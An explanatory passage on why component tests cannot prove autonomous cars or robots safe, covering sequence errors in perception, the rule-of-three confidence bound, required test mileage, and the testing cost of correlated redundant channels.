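Tests of individual components can't show that the whole machine is safe, partly because they usually measure the wrong thing. *The missing link* (2021) notes that a perception component works on one image at a time, while danger usually comes from a sequence of errors. If the component repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, the car may calculate the wrong speed for it and turn left into its path.

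Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians across a set of images. The first misses every pedestrian in one image out of a hundred, and a tracker easily fills the gaps. The second misses the same one pedestrian out of a hundred in every image. Both have the same score, but a car with the second detector could run that person over. *The missing link* proposes an explicit formula that relates errors in single images to dangerous sequences, with a different formula for each set of conditions where necessary.

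To make a claim about the whole machine without such assumptions, engineers have to test the whole machine. If it fails with probability $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $N$ miles without a failure is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. This falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3. After $N$ miles without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

$$\frac{3}{N}$$

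Whether it runs on a stack or a single model, a household robot would have to perform 3,000 tasks in a row without breaking anything to support a claim of less than one breakage per 1,000 tasks. That is more than Toyota's total of about 1,800 real-robot attempts.

Cars need far more testing. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that the average driver in Germany causes at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. To show that a self-driving car is at least that safe, a company would need to drive 750 million kilometres (about 470 million miles) without a fatal crash. Claiming that it is ten times as safe would require 4.7 billion miles. If one fatal crash occurred during the test, the 3 in the rule would rise to about 4.7. Waymo's 220 million driverless miles would be less than half of what the weaker claim requires, even if none of its crashes had been fatal. Those miles also covered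 several versions of the software.

Injuries are roughly a hundred times as common as deaths in German traffic, so testing a claim about injuries takes only about a hundredth of the driving distance needed for one about deaths. Waymo's record is therefore already informative about injuries but still leaves some doubt about deaths.

Redundancy can reduce the testing needed, but by much less if the channels' errors are even slightly correlated. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that, under their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a perception system is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled images, and labelling them would cost more than a trillion euros. With two independent channels, separate tests of each would need only 52 million images in total. A correlation of 0.01 between the channels' errors would raise that total to 37 billion. The correlations measured for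 the pairs of networks trained without the extra penalty were far higher, at 0.57 to 0.74.

To prove that the correlation is low enough to ignore, a company would have to show that the two channels almost never fail on the same image, but such failures are too rare to measure. Gottschalk and colleagues found that this proof would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly.
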